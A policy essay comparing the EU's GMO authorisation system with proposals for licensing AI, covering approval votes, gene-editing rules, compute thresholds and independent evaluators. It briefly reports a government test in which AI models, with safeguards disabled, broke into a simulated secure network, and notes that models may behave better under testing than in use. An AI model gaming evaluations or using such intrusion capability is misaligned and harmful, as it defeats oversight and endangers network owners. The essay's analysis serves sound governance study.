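# The EU's authorisation system for genetically modified organisms as a model and a warning for AI licensing

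## How the EU authorises GMOs, and why AI policy writers study it

In the European Union (EU), a company may not sell, import or grow a genetically modified organism (GMO) without permission from public authorities. The company submits evidence of safety, scientists at an EU agency review it, and the European Commission and the member states then decide. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) want a comparable rule, called AI licensing, under which nobody may develop or release certain AI systems until a public authority agrees. Both schemes require a new technology to stay off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe enough. Under the alternative, which applies to most software, the maker may sell first and others must prove harm.

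The EU first adopted the stricter answer in its GMO law in 1990, so there is a long record of what happens when governments ask for proof first. Understanding that record requires a rough knowledge of how the authorisation system works.

### Two laws and one application

Under EU law, a GMO is an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has changed in a way that "does not occur naturally by mating or natural recombination" (as quoted by Ecolex, a database of environmental law). A maize plant with a bacterial gene for an insect-killing protein is therefore a GMO, while one produced by ordinary crossing is not, whatever its properties. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted rules that exempt some gene-edited plants, according to Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026).

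The European Union authorises GMOs mainly under two laws. One, *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), covers deliberate release, meaning any intentional introduction of a GMO into the environment without specific containment measures. (Contained laboratory work has its own rules.) The Directive applies both to field trials and to placing GMOs on the market, including seed for farmers to plant. For a field trial, a company or university applies to the authority of the country where the field lies, and that authority decides. For market approval, other member states may object, and if they maintain their objections, the decision moves to EU level. In both cases, according to biosafety.be's *EU regulatory framework*, a Belgian reference guide, the authorities assess environmental risk case by case using a common method, and monitoring continues after release.

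The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003* (2003) covers food and animal feed that are GMOs, contain them or are made from them. For example, it covers the oil pressed from a GM soybean as well as the bean.

A seed company that wants to sell a new GM soybean in the EU as food and feed files a dossier with the competent authority of one member state, which passes it to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the agency that gives the EU scientific advice on food risks. EFSA reviews the company's studies and aims to deliver an opinion within six months, but any request for more data pauses the deadline. It publishes the opinion, and the public has 30 days to comment. The Commission then has three months to draft a decision, which may differ from EFSA's opinion if the Commission explains why. A committee of member state representatives votes on the draft, in a procedure called comitology.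 Approval takes a qualified majority of at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU population. If the committee approves the draft, the Commission adopts it. If there is no qualified majority for or against, which is common with GMOs, the file goes to an appeal committee and may then return to the Commission. An authorisation lasts ten years, and the company must apply for renewal before it expires or stop selling the soybean.

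An EU authorisation covers only the uses a company applied for, so permission to import a GM crop for food and feed does not include permission to cultivate it. Cultivation requires a fuller environmental assessment because it puts living plants into European fields, and since 2015 member states have been able to ban the cultivation of a crop on their own territory even where the EU has authorised it. The EU has authorised dozens of GM maize, soybean, rapeseed and cotton varieties for import, but its farmers commercially grow only one GM crop, the insect-resistant maize MON 810, which the EU cleared in 1998. Writers who say Europe "bans GMOs" are thinking of cultivation, and those who say it regularly approves them are thinking of imports, so a comparison with AI has to specify which it means.

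### Precaution, and who judges what

The first article of the Directive bases its aims on the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to restrict something that may cause serious harm before science has established the harm with certainty. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, traces the principle's place in EU law to the Maastricht treaty of 1992. Its example of precaution in practice is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires extensive laboratory and human trials before a new drug goes on sale, monitors it afterwards, and leaves the burden of proof with the developer.

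The example helps distinguish the precautionary principle from a rule of prior approval, which people often confuse. The principle permits action under uncertainty, but it does not by itself fix how grave the suspected harm must be, how much evidence is enough, or who must produce it. A rule of prior approval requires the maker to produce the evidence, and a country can adopt such a rule without any treaty commitment to precaution. Someone could therefore support licences for AI and still reject the way the EU has applied precaution to crops.

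EU food law also separates risk assessment from risk management. EFSA carries out the risk assessment, a scientific judgement of how likely and how serious a product's harms are. The Commission and the member states then make the political decision about what to permit in light of that judgement, which is called risk management. The Commission may weigh "other legitimate factors" besides EFSA's opinion, so a minister can accept every line of that opinion on a maize variety and still vote against authorising it. Much of the quarrel over GMOs is about whether this is a proper use of democratic authority or a way of ignoring the evidence.

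### What a licence for AI would involve

Proposals for AI licensing differ mainly in when they would require permission. Mark and Scher (2025) call such licensing "approval regulation" in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how it would fare in American courts. They consider requiring approval before a developer trains a model, before it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or before it opens an API (the interface through which customers' software uses the model). At each stage, the developer would have to demonstrate safety through testing, analysis and threat modelling. GMO law has roughly similar stages, from the contained laboratory to the field trial and then to the market.

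*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a gradual route to requiring approval before training. Companies would first have to notify the government of planned training runs for the most capable models. As the risks grew, they would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that operators of nuclear plants already prepare. Regulators might eventually start to approve particular runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) also argues for seriously considering approval regulation, but lists much work that must be done before it could be effective.

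Opponents object to the default itself. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay, uses the history of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites expert estimates that these and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. It also says that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from discovery to registration, whereas AI models "often come and go in just 10-15 months", and that large firms can withstand the wait better than start-ups can. The mismatch in speed is a serious problem for any licensing scheme, and Mark and Scher, who favour one, concede that administrative procedure may be too slow. The death toll is weaker evidence than it looks, because the essay gives no figure for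 the harm that FDA review prevented, so nobody can tell from it whether the caution did more harm than good.

The argument reached the White House in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that on 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said future AI models that create security vulnerabilities should be released after they have been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The idea met resistance from the technology industry and elsewhere in the White House, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The order President Trump signed in June did not adopt this idea. California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models* quotes a clause under which nothing in the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement"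 for new models.

Attention has since moved to Congress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government stop unsafe models. On 4 December the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal to require independent safety testing before use or deployment and to ban the most dangerous systems. A power to block is weaker than a licence because the government must act to stop a model. Compulsory testing is closer to a licence, but it becomes one only if somebody has to approve the result.

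### The EU AI Act takes another route

The EU mostly did not copy its GMO law when it regulated AI. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images for facial recognition databases. The next level covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. A third level, which includes chatbots, carries lighter transparency duties, and the Act sets no rules for the many remaining uses.

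For high-risk systems, the central instrument is conformity assessment, a check that a product meets set requirements. The maker often does this check itself, and no official decides the individual case. Some systems need an outside assessor, which may be a private body designated by a national authority. The Act's closest equivalent to a GMO authorisation is a narrow provision in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer. The provision makes the Commission responsible for checks before marketing on systems that both need an outside assessor and are supervised by the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator.

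General-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and AI agents, fall under separate rules. Their providers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Providers need no permission to release a model, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

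If EU officials do nothing, an AI model stays on the market, but a GM soybean cannot be sold because it needs their authorisation first.

Much of the AI Act does not apply yet. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the 2026 changes.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
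| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the bans and of the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring (originally August 2026) |
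| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The amending regulation attributes the postponement to unfinished technical standards and to member states' delays in setting up their authorities. It also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless the maker significantly changes the design. Conformity assessment under the Act therefore has no track record to compare with two decades of GMO decisions, and will have none before the end of 2027.

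### A model for some writers, a warning for others

Supporters of licensing can cite GMO law as a case in which a very large market has for decades kept products out until their makers documented their safety. Others see the same history as one in which politics took over an approval procedure while investment went elsewhere. Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* presents GMO law as a warning.

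Few writers explicitly compare AI licensing with the EU's GMO system, whether as a model or as a warning, because most licensing proposals are modelled on the American drug regulator, the FDA. The AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* finds calls for an "FDA for AI" going back to 2017. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws lessons from the FDA for foundation models (also called general-purpose models), but expressly leaves aside the agency's political economy, which is where the European case has most to add. The FDA both reviews the evidence on a drug and decides whether to approve it. In the EU, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews the evidence on a GMO, but the Commission and national governments decide on approval, and many of those governments have voted against products that EFSA considered safe.

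## What must be shown before release, and which products must be tested

When EFSA calls a GM crop safe, it relies almost entirely on studies that the company seeking authorisation designs or commissions, pays for and submits. Since 2021, companies have had to notify EFSA of a study when they commission it, which makes it harder to leave an unfavourable result out of the dossier.

### From the dossier to the opinion

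The review of a GM maize starts with its DNA. The applicant reports what it inserted, where in the genome the insert landed, how many copies there are, whether they stay stable over generations and whether they interrupt any of the plant's own genes. The applicant also checks any new protein against databases of known toxins and allergens.

Much then depends on a field trial, in which the applicant grows the maize at eight or more sites beside a conventional counterpart, a non-GM maize with as similar a genetic background as possible, and beside several commercial varieties. The applicant measures traits such as yield, height, protein and natural toxins, and runs two statistical tests on each. The difference test starts from the assumption that the GM maize matches its counterpart, unless the data reveal a difference. The equivalence test starts from the assumption that the GM maize lies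 outside the normal range of the commercial varieties, unless the applicant's data show that it lies inside. A small, noisy trial can pass the difference test because it detects no difference, but it will fail the equivalence test.

EFSA's experts concentrate on how the modified crop differs from the conventional one. They consider whether a new protein is toxic or could cause allergies, and whether the food is as nourishing as before. Since 2013 the EU has also required a 90-day study in which rodents eat the whole food, although EFSA had advised asking for one only when earlier results gave a reason to.

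The environmental part is short for imported grain, because the main concern is spilled grain sprouting by the roadside. Cultivation requires much more. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), a new law on gene-edited plants, lists the usual subjects: whether the plant could become invasive, whether its genes could spread, and how it affects the pests it targets, other species, farming and the soil. For each possible harm, the applicant combines its size and likelihood and describes the uncertainty.

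Under Regulation 1829/2003, the national authority has 14 days to acknowledge an application, EFSA has six months for its part and the Commission has three, which adds up to a little over nine months. A request for more data can pause EFSA's time limit for a year if the answer needs another season of field trials. After approval, if farmers grow the crop, the company must watch for effects identified in the assessment, such as insects becoming resistant to the plant's toxin, and for unforeseen effects.

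### What to compare an AI model with

The procedure depends on comparing the GM plant with one that people already accept. EFSA assesses whether GM maize adds risk compared with conventional maize, which has a long history of use, though it isn't completely harmless. No advanced AI model has a comparable history of use.

The developer's previous model is the easiest substitute. Comparing a new model with it would show regulators what had changed. But if each version need only resemble the last, small increases in risk add up over a few releases, and nobody established that the first model in the series was safe. A better substitute might be a group of people who attempt a harmful task without the model. This would measure added risk, as the maize trial does, but it would need a separate experiment for every harm, and the baseline would shift whenever those people gained access to other models.

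### Which plants need the test

Whether a plant must go through EFSA's assessment depends on how breeders made it, regardless of how it behaves in the field. The 2001 Directive exempts some older techniques. The most important is mutagenesis, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause many random mutations in seeds, then pick the useful plants. The Directive did not make clear whether this exemption also covered gene editing, which can change a few chosen letters of DNA.

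The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and other groups took the question to court. In July 2018 the Court of Justice held, in Case C-528/16, that the exemption did not extend to mutagenesis techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since the Directive. It reasoned that legislators had exempted the older methods because of their long safety record, which the newer ones lacked. Oddly, a breeder could irradiate seeds and sell the resulting plant without a GMO dossier, while a competitor who produced the same mutation by gene editing needed a full one. Inspectors could not tell the two plants apart, because no analytical method distinguishes plants with identical DNA, as the EU's network of GMO laboratories reported in 2023.

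Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, adopted in June 2026, changes the regulatory trigger for plants made with certain new genomic techniques (NGTs). It covers targeted mutagenesis, which alters DNA at chosen places, and cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from the same species or one that breeders can cross with it. Plants with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law.

A plant belongs to category 1 (NGT-1) if its changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The European Parliament and Council set numerical limits to define this. In targeted mutagenesis, each substitution or insertion may involve at most 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, while deletions may be of any length. No protein-coding sequence may carry more than three of these changes. Cisgenic inserts may be longer, but in general they must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes. The plant may carry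 at most 20 changes in total per copy of the genome, so bread wheat, which has six copies, may carry three times as many as barley, which has two.

An authority checks these facts before release but does not assess risk. NGT-1 plants then follow roughly the same rules as conventional ones, although organic farmers may not use them. All other plants made with these techniques fall into category 2 (NGT-2) and still need authorisation, with data requirements that vary from case to case. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) mentions low-gluten wheat and drought-tolerant maize among the plants that companies already sell or are developing outside the EU.

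A plant cannot be NGT-1, however few edits it has, if its developer meant to make it tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide. Legislators feared resistant weeds, heavier spraying and harm to pollinators. They conceded that herbicide-tolerant crops can cause the weed problem "regardless of the breeding technique", yet GMO law still does not cover herbicide-tolerant crops bred conventionally. Under the reform, the breeding method therefore determines whether the law applies, while the number of edits and the trait determine how strict its requirements are.

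According to the European Commission, the rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 and apply from 17 July 2028. That is almost ten years after the court ruling whose consequences they correct. Until the rules apply, gene-edited plants need full GMO authorisation.

Ingredients Network's *EU pushes ahead on ‘more innovative plant breeding’* (2026) reported that consumer groups had raised concerns before the vote. Breeders also worried that patents would limit their access to edited plants. The sharpest scientific objection came from the French food safety agency, ANSES, which argued in 2023 that the draft's limits on the size and number of edits did not correspond to risk. EFSA replied in 2024 that changes similar in kind and number also arise in conventional breeding, so the risks should be similar. This is a sound reason to treat edited and conventionally bred plants alike, but it does not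 show that 20 edits are safe and 21 are not.

### Training compute as a trigger

AI law already has a trigger of this type. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Like the GMO definition, this threshold is based on how a product is made. It is better justified because more computation has generally produced more capable models, whereas moving a gene between species does not generally make a plant more dangerous.

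It also goes out of date faster. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that more efficient algorithms and improvements made after training can put new frontier models within reach of smaller organisations. They also report criticism that existing legal definitions cover some systems they shouldn't and miss others they should.

One partial remedy, based on the NGT rules, would be to keep the compute threshold and add a list of exclusions. A model below the threshold would still face full review if it had a listed capability, such as breaking into secure networks. But the plant rules depend on the traits a breeder *intended* to introduce, which the breeder can declare before the first field trial. An AI developer often finds out what a model can do only by testing it, so much of the safety test would be done before anyone knew whether the model needed one.

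### Where approval fits AI badly, and where it might work

Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell wrote about drugs, not crops. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results, and they say that to work it needs, among other things, a stable product. A drug regulator can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. Customers can retrain an AI model on new data or build it into software that gives it tools, and either can change the risk. The companies that do this often know less about the model than its developer does, so they are poorly placed to test it.

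GMO law deals with a milder version of the problem. An authorisation covers one particular insertion of DNA, and ordinary breeding passes that insertion on unchanged. The NGT rules likewise let the conventionally bred offspring of an NGT-1 plant keep its status, but require a new check if somebody edits the offspring again. An AI licence could similarly list the changes that reopen an approval. That list would be harder to write, because nobody has as much experience of how retraining changes a model as breeders have of how crossing changes a plant. A GMO authorisation can also separate import from cultivation, but an AI licence would be harder to divide by use, because the same general-purpose model can write a school essay or attack a network.

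Carpenter and Ezell also observe that a drug that fails its trials does little harm on the shelf, whereas a thief could copy and use an unreleased model. They therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run. GM plants resemble AI more than drugs do in this respect, because pollen and seed can leave a trial field. The EU therefore requires consent for the trial as well as for the sale.

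The paper's most serious doubt is whether catastrophic risk from AI can be measured. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, for example, and can estimate how often it happens. Catastrophic harm from AI has no established warning signs, and there is often no basis for estimating its probability. Testers can attack a model to find its weaknesses, but they tend to try attacks they have already imagined. The paper compares this with the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during testing than in use.

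Enforcement is the other main obstacle. In one study they cite, five years after the FDA approved their drugs, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to conduct follow-up studies.

Carpenter and Ezell nonetheless think that approval could become workable. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators may be able to detect it, and if costs keep the number of developers small, a regulator can watch them all. Drug companies also have a reason to behave well towards the FDA, because they will soon need its approval for another product. AI companies release models far more often and would presumably have the same reason. Approval could also develop out of lighter rules. American drug law began in 1906 with inspection and removal from the market, added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. Carpenter and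 Ezell admit that with this gradual approach, a catastrophe may happen before the necessary lessons have been learned. The EU did the opposite with GMOs and required approval in 1990, before any GM crop was on sale.

### How much evidence of danger a rule needs

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty under international law to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law and connect it to the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. They accept that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is, but argue that the possible harm is so large that uncertainty cannot excuse inaction.

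EU case law on GMOs partly supports an argument like this. In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (2003), the Court of Justice considered Italy's suspension of trade in foods from several GM maize lines. The foods had reached the market through a simplified procedure for products substantially equivalent to existing ones. The Court accepted that a government may temporarily restrict such a food before anyone has proved harm. But it required a risk assessment as complete as the circumstances allow, and it ruled out measures based on a purely hypothetical risk. By that standard, a government could restrict AI before a disaster occurred, but it would need evidence of the risk as well as a coherent account of how the disaster might happen.

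There is still little evidence that GM crops themselves cause harm. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review of two decades of commercial growing by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe to eat than conventional ones. It also found that the way farmers used herbicides on tolerant crops had made herbicide-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. We can't tell from this record how much the safety tests contributed to safety, because regulators had reviewed most of the crops before they were grown commercially.

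The evidence on AI is of another kind. An example is the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a British government body, built a simulated company network, or "range", with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that building it took five months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

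The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In GMO assessment terms, the test identified a hazard but did not measure exposure, which depends on how well the safeguards hold, who gets access and how real companies defend themselves. GM crops have the reverse record, with decades of exposure and little sign of a hazard, so their record is a poor reason to expect that tests of AI will also find nothing. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that a regulator could have learned little from the safety of an earlier model.

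According to Constantin, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it later that month, and the institute announced its results on 1 December. Under GMO law, the public would have seen the assessor's opinion and had 30 days to comment on it before anyone could sell the product.

### Who examines the evidence

EFSA's independence comes from its legal position. The EU budget pays for it, outside scientists on its GMO panel declare their interests, and an applicant cannot choose another assessor. But in 2012 the European Court of Auditors found that EFSA and three other EU agencies did not manage conflicts of interest adequately. EFSA also depends on applicants' own data.

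Outside assessors of AI have a weaker legal position than EFSA's experts but, in some cases, better access to the product, which EFSA's experts rarely handle so directly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report, also uses evidence from METR's previous review. For that earlier review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version of the report under review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

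The arrangements became more regular in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The company may require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, under which it can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. Both companies let these assessors in voluntarily, and an unfavourable report does not keep a model off the market.

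## Who decides, and what happens when governments cannot agree

EFSA gives an opinion on each product, but the Commission and the 27 national governments decide whether it can go on the market. The governments' votes have hardly ever produced a result, so most applications have fallen under the rules for a failed vote.

### What each vote leads to

Governments first vote in the Standing Committee on Plants, Animals, Food and Feed, and they send more senior people to the appeal committee. The Commission chairs both committees but has no vote.

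| Result | Standing committee | Appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority for | The Commission authorises the crop | The Commission authorises the crop |
| Qualified majority against | The Commission may amend the draft and try again, or go to the appeal committee | The Commission may not authorise the crop |
| No opinion | The Commission has the same two options | The Commission may authorise the crop |

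When the appeal committee delivers "no opinion", Regulation 1829/2003 still requires a decision on the application, and the comitology rules leave that decision to the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026). The Commission could refuse, but the company could challenge the refusal in court. It normally approves applications for imports.

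Suppose 14 states with 50% of the EU population vote for a new GM soybean, eight states with 30% vote against, and five states with 20% abstain. Approval requires a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of the 27 states, meaning 15, with at least 65% of the population. The supporters meet neither requirement. Rejection requires the same majority, which the opponents also lack, so the result is "no opinion".

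Both thresholds are shares of all member states and of the whole EU population, including those whose governments abstain. An abstention therefore makes approval as hard as a vote against does. If the five abstaining governments had voted in favour, the soybean would have passed with 19 states and 70% of the population. But abstaining also makes rejection harder, and in the appeal committee it helps send the decision to the Commission, which will probably approve. A minister can thus avoid publicly supporting GM soybeans, which matters to voters at home, while livestock farmers still get their imported feed.

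### How governments have voted

*EU Member States’ Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) reports voting results on 50 GM crops from 2003 to 2015. The data include 61 ballots in the standing committee and 57 at the next stage, which was the Council of ministers until the appeal committee replaced it. The standing committee reached a qualified majority once, and the Council and the appeal committee never did.

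The paper then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes vote, to test what predicted support. At the Council and appeal stage, a model based only on which state was voting scored 0.44 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 (no better than guessing from the overall average) towards 1. Adding the year, the type of crop, its new trait, its intended use and the applicant's home region raised the score only to 0.47. The standing committee results were similar, at 0.45 and 0.49.

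Austria never voted for an approval, while the Netherlands supported every one at the later stage. Italy, France, Bulgaria and Ireland abstained in at least 40% of their standing committee votes. Support varied a little by crop, with governments giving more to carnations with altered petal colour than to oilseed rape. The standing committee gave less support to cultivation, although it saw very few such applications. Support also rose slightly over the years, but Smart and colleagues doubted that it would ever reach a qualified majority, because Germany, France and Italy held so much of the voting weight and seemed unlikely to all change sides.

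Smart and colleagues describe the result as gridlock, and the vote counts support that description. The regressions are harder to interpret. The study covers only crops that EFSA had already found safe, so it cannot show how governments would vote on a crop that EFSA considered dangerous. A government that always votes the same way may also have considered reasons for doing so, since one that objects to GM farming in general will oppose every crop on the same grounds. Smart and colleagues cite research by Mühlböck and Tosun that linked votes to public fear of GMOs, the importance of farming and organic farming in a country, and the minister's party. Governments seem to have been voting on GM crops as a class, although the procedure was designed to judge each crop separately.

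Recent cases have gone the same way. In October 2023, EU Reporter (2023) reported that the Commission had authorised GM maize for food and feed after both committees failed to reach a qualified majority. In December 2025, the standing committee reached no opinion on renewing the authorisation of T25 maize. The appeal committee did the same in January 2026, and the Commission renewed the authorisation in March. Votes on a related maize, NK603 × T25, also produced no opinion in April and June, and the Commission renewed its authorisation on 29 June.

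Each of these two renewals took about two years from application to decision. EFSA's opinion came out after roughly 17 months for T25 and 19 months for NK603 × T25, and the drafting and voting then took about seven months in each case. A faster vote would have helped, but most of the delay came before any government had voted.

### From the moratorium to national bans

Governments have also blocked GMOs without holding a vote. The EU authorised no new GMO for more than five years after October 1998, although no legislature had passed a ban. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would try to suspend new authorisations until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing, and applications stalled. This de facto moratorium ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweetcorn on which ministers had failed to agree.

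The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had operated a moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, causing "undue delay" in breach of the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. The panel also ruled against bans that six member states had placed on crops the EU had already approved, because the governments had not based them on a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether GM crops were safe, or whether a country may require approval before sale. The EU could therefore keep its licensing system, but could not leave applications undecided for years. A foreign AI developer facing similar delays could not rely on that agreement, because it does not cover software.

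The case of maize 1507 lasted much longer than the moratorium. Pioneer, an American seed company, applied in 2001 for European farmers to be allowed to grow this maize, which produces its own insecticide and tolerates the herbicide glufosinate. EFSA gave a favourable opinion in 2005 and stood by it in later reviews. *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (2017), a post by the agricultural economist Alan Matthews on the CAP Reform blog, recounts that Pioneer twice took the Commission to court for not following the approval procedure. In September 2013 the EU's General Court held that the Commission had failed to act by not putting a proposal to the ministers.

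In February 2014 ministers discussed the Commission's proposal to authorise maize 1507 for cultivation. They took no formal vote, but five states supported the maize and 19 opposed it. The opponents were more than two thirds of the 28 states, but they held just under 60% of the weighted votes then in use, too few to reject the proposal. The result was "no opinion", and the Commission still did not authorise the maize. It asked EFSA to look at new studies, and EFSA found no reason to change its conclusions. In January 2017 the standing committee again failed to decide, with eight states for and 13 against. Twenty-five years after Pioneer applied, EU farmers still do not grow maize 1507 commercially.

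When governments have failed to agree, the Commission has approved imports but delayed cultivation indefinitely. EFSA's advice was favourable in both cases, so the Commission was probably just less willing to overrule so many governments on what could be grown in their own countryside.

In 2015 the EU began allowing national cultivation bans to get around this problem. Under Directive (EU) 2015/412, a government may ban a crop for reasons such as farm policy, land use or socio-economic effects, as long as the ban does not contradict EFSA's environmental assessment. The Commission hoped that governments with bans would stop blocking the crop for others. By January 2017, according to CAP Reform, 19 states had excluded all or part of their territory from cultivation of the crops then before the committee. Four states that had opposed maize 1507 in 2014, including Italy, now supported it, and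 three others moved from opposition to abstention. But Sweden moved from support to opposition, and there was still no qualified majority.

The Commission also proposed letting states ban the use of authorised GM food and feed, but Parliament rejected this in October 2015, partly because members thought it unworkable without border checks. National opt-outs from an AI licence would have the same problem. A ban on growing GM crops covers fields inside one country, but anyone can copy a published model across a border. A country that banned the model would also be no safer from an attack launched elsewhere.

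### Parliament's objections and the case for a political decision

The European Parliament has no vote on individual GMOs, but it can object. Its resolution of 8 July, *Genetically modified maize NK603 × T25* (2026), lists 98 earlier objections to GMO authorisations since 2014. Members adopted it by 460 votes to 189, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 115(2) and (3)*. These objections are not binding, as Eunews noted in a report on a GM soybean. The European Commission holds that Parliament's right of scrutiny covers only whether the Commission has exceeded its powers. On that view, the Commission need not answer other complaints, though in practice it does.

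Some of those complaints concern matters that no safety assessment could settle. The maize NK603 × T25 tolerates the herbicide glufosinate, whose EU approval expired in 2018. Parliament objects that European farmers must compete with imports grown using a chemical they may not use, and that such crops tie farmers abroad to particular herbicides. In response to a similar objection about T25, the Commission said that residue limits protect consumers and that it is studying how to treat imports produced with banned pesticides. Toxicologists can judge how much residue is harmful, but they have no special authority on whether this competition is fair.

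Jean-Claude Juncker, president of the Commission from 2014 to 2019, made the best argument for letting elected governments decide. He wanted their majority view to have "at least the same weight as scientific advice", and complained that the law forced the Commission to authorise GMOs even when a clear majority of states was against them. That was true of maize 1507 in 2014, but by 2017 only 13 of the 28 states voted against it. In the data of Smart and colleagues, an average of about 44% of states voted in favour on each ballot, while the rest voted against, abstained or were absent. If governments have objections of principle, the 2015 directive lets them act on those objections more honestly, because a government that wants a ban must adopt one itself and give a reason.

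Parliament wants a simpler rule, under which the Commission could authorise a GMO only if a qualified majority of governments voted in favour. Going by the votes up to 2015, this rule would have stopped nearly every application. It would in effect ban new GM imports, even though hardly any government has had to propose a ban.

In 2017 the Commission proposed a smaller change, which would have excluded abstentions from the count in the appeal committee. In the invented soybean case, supporters would then have made up 14 of the 22 states voting for or against (64%) and 62.5% of their population, still slightly short of the 65% required. Neither Parliament nor the Council adopted the proposal, and the Commission withdrew it in July 2025.

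### Choices for an AI licence

An AI licensing law would have to settle who decides, by what majority, and what happens if they reach no decision. GMO law shows why the fallback rule matters so much. When approval and rejection both need a large majority, many votes produce neither, and the fallback rule determines the outcome.

Lowering the required majority would shrink the gap. If approval took a simple majority of member states, the soybean would have passed with 14 of 27. But the 14 least populous member states have only about 12% of the EU's people, and it would be odd to let them license a dangerous technology for everyone else. Adding a population requirement would prevent that but bring back some of the deadlock.

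For the remaining cases, the law could treat silence as refusal, treat it as permission, or hand the decision to another body. The EU chose the third option, which let governments avoid responsibility and did not guarantee an answer, as Pioneer discovered. It would be better for refusal or permission to take effect automatically on a fixed date. Refusal seems the safer default when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Permission is easier to defend for a model available only through an API, because the developer can still switch it off, although that would not undo harm already done.

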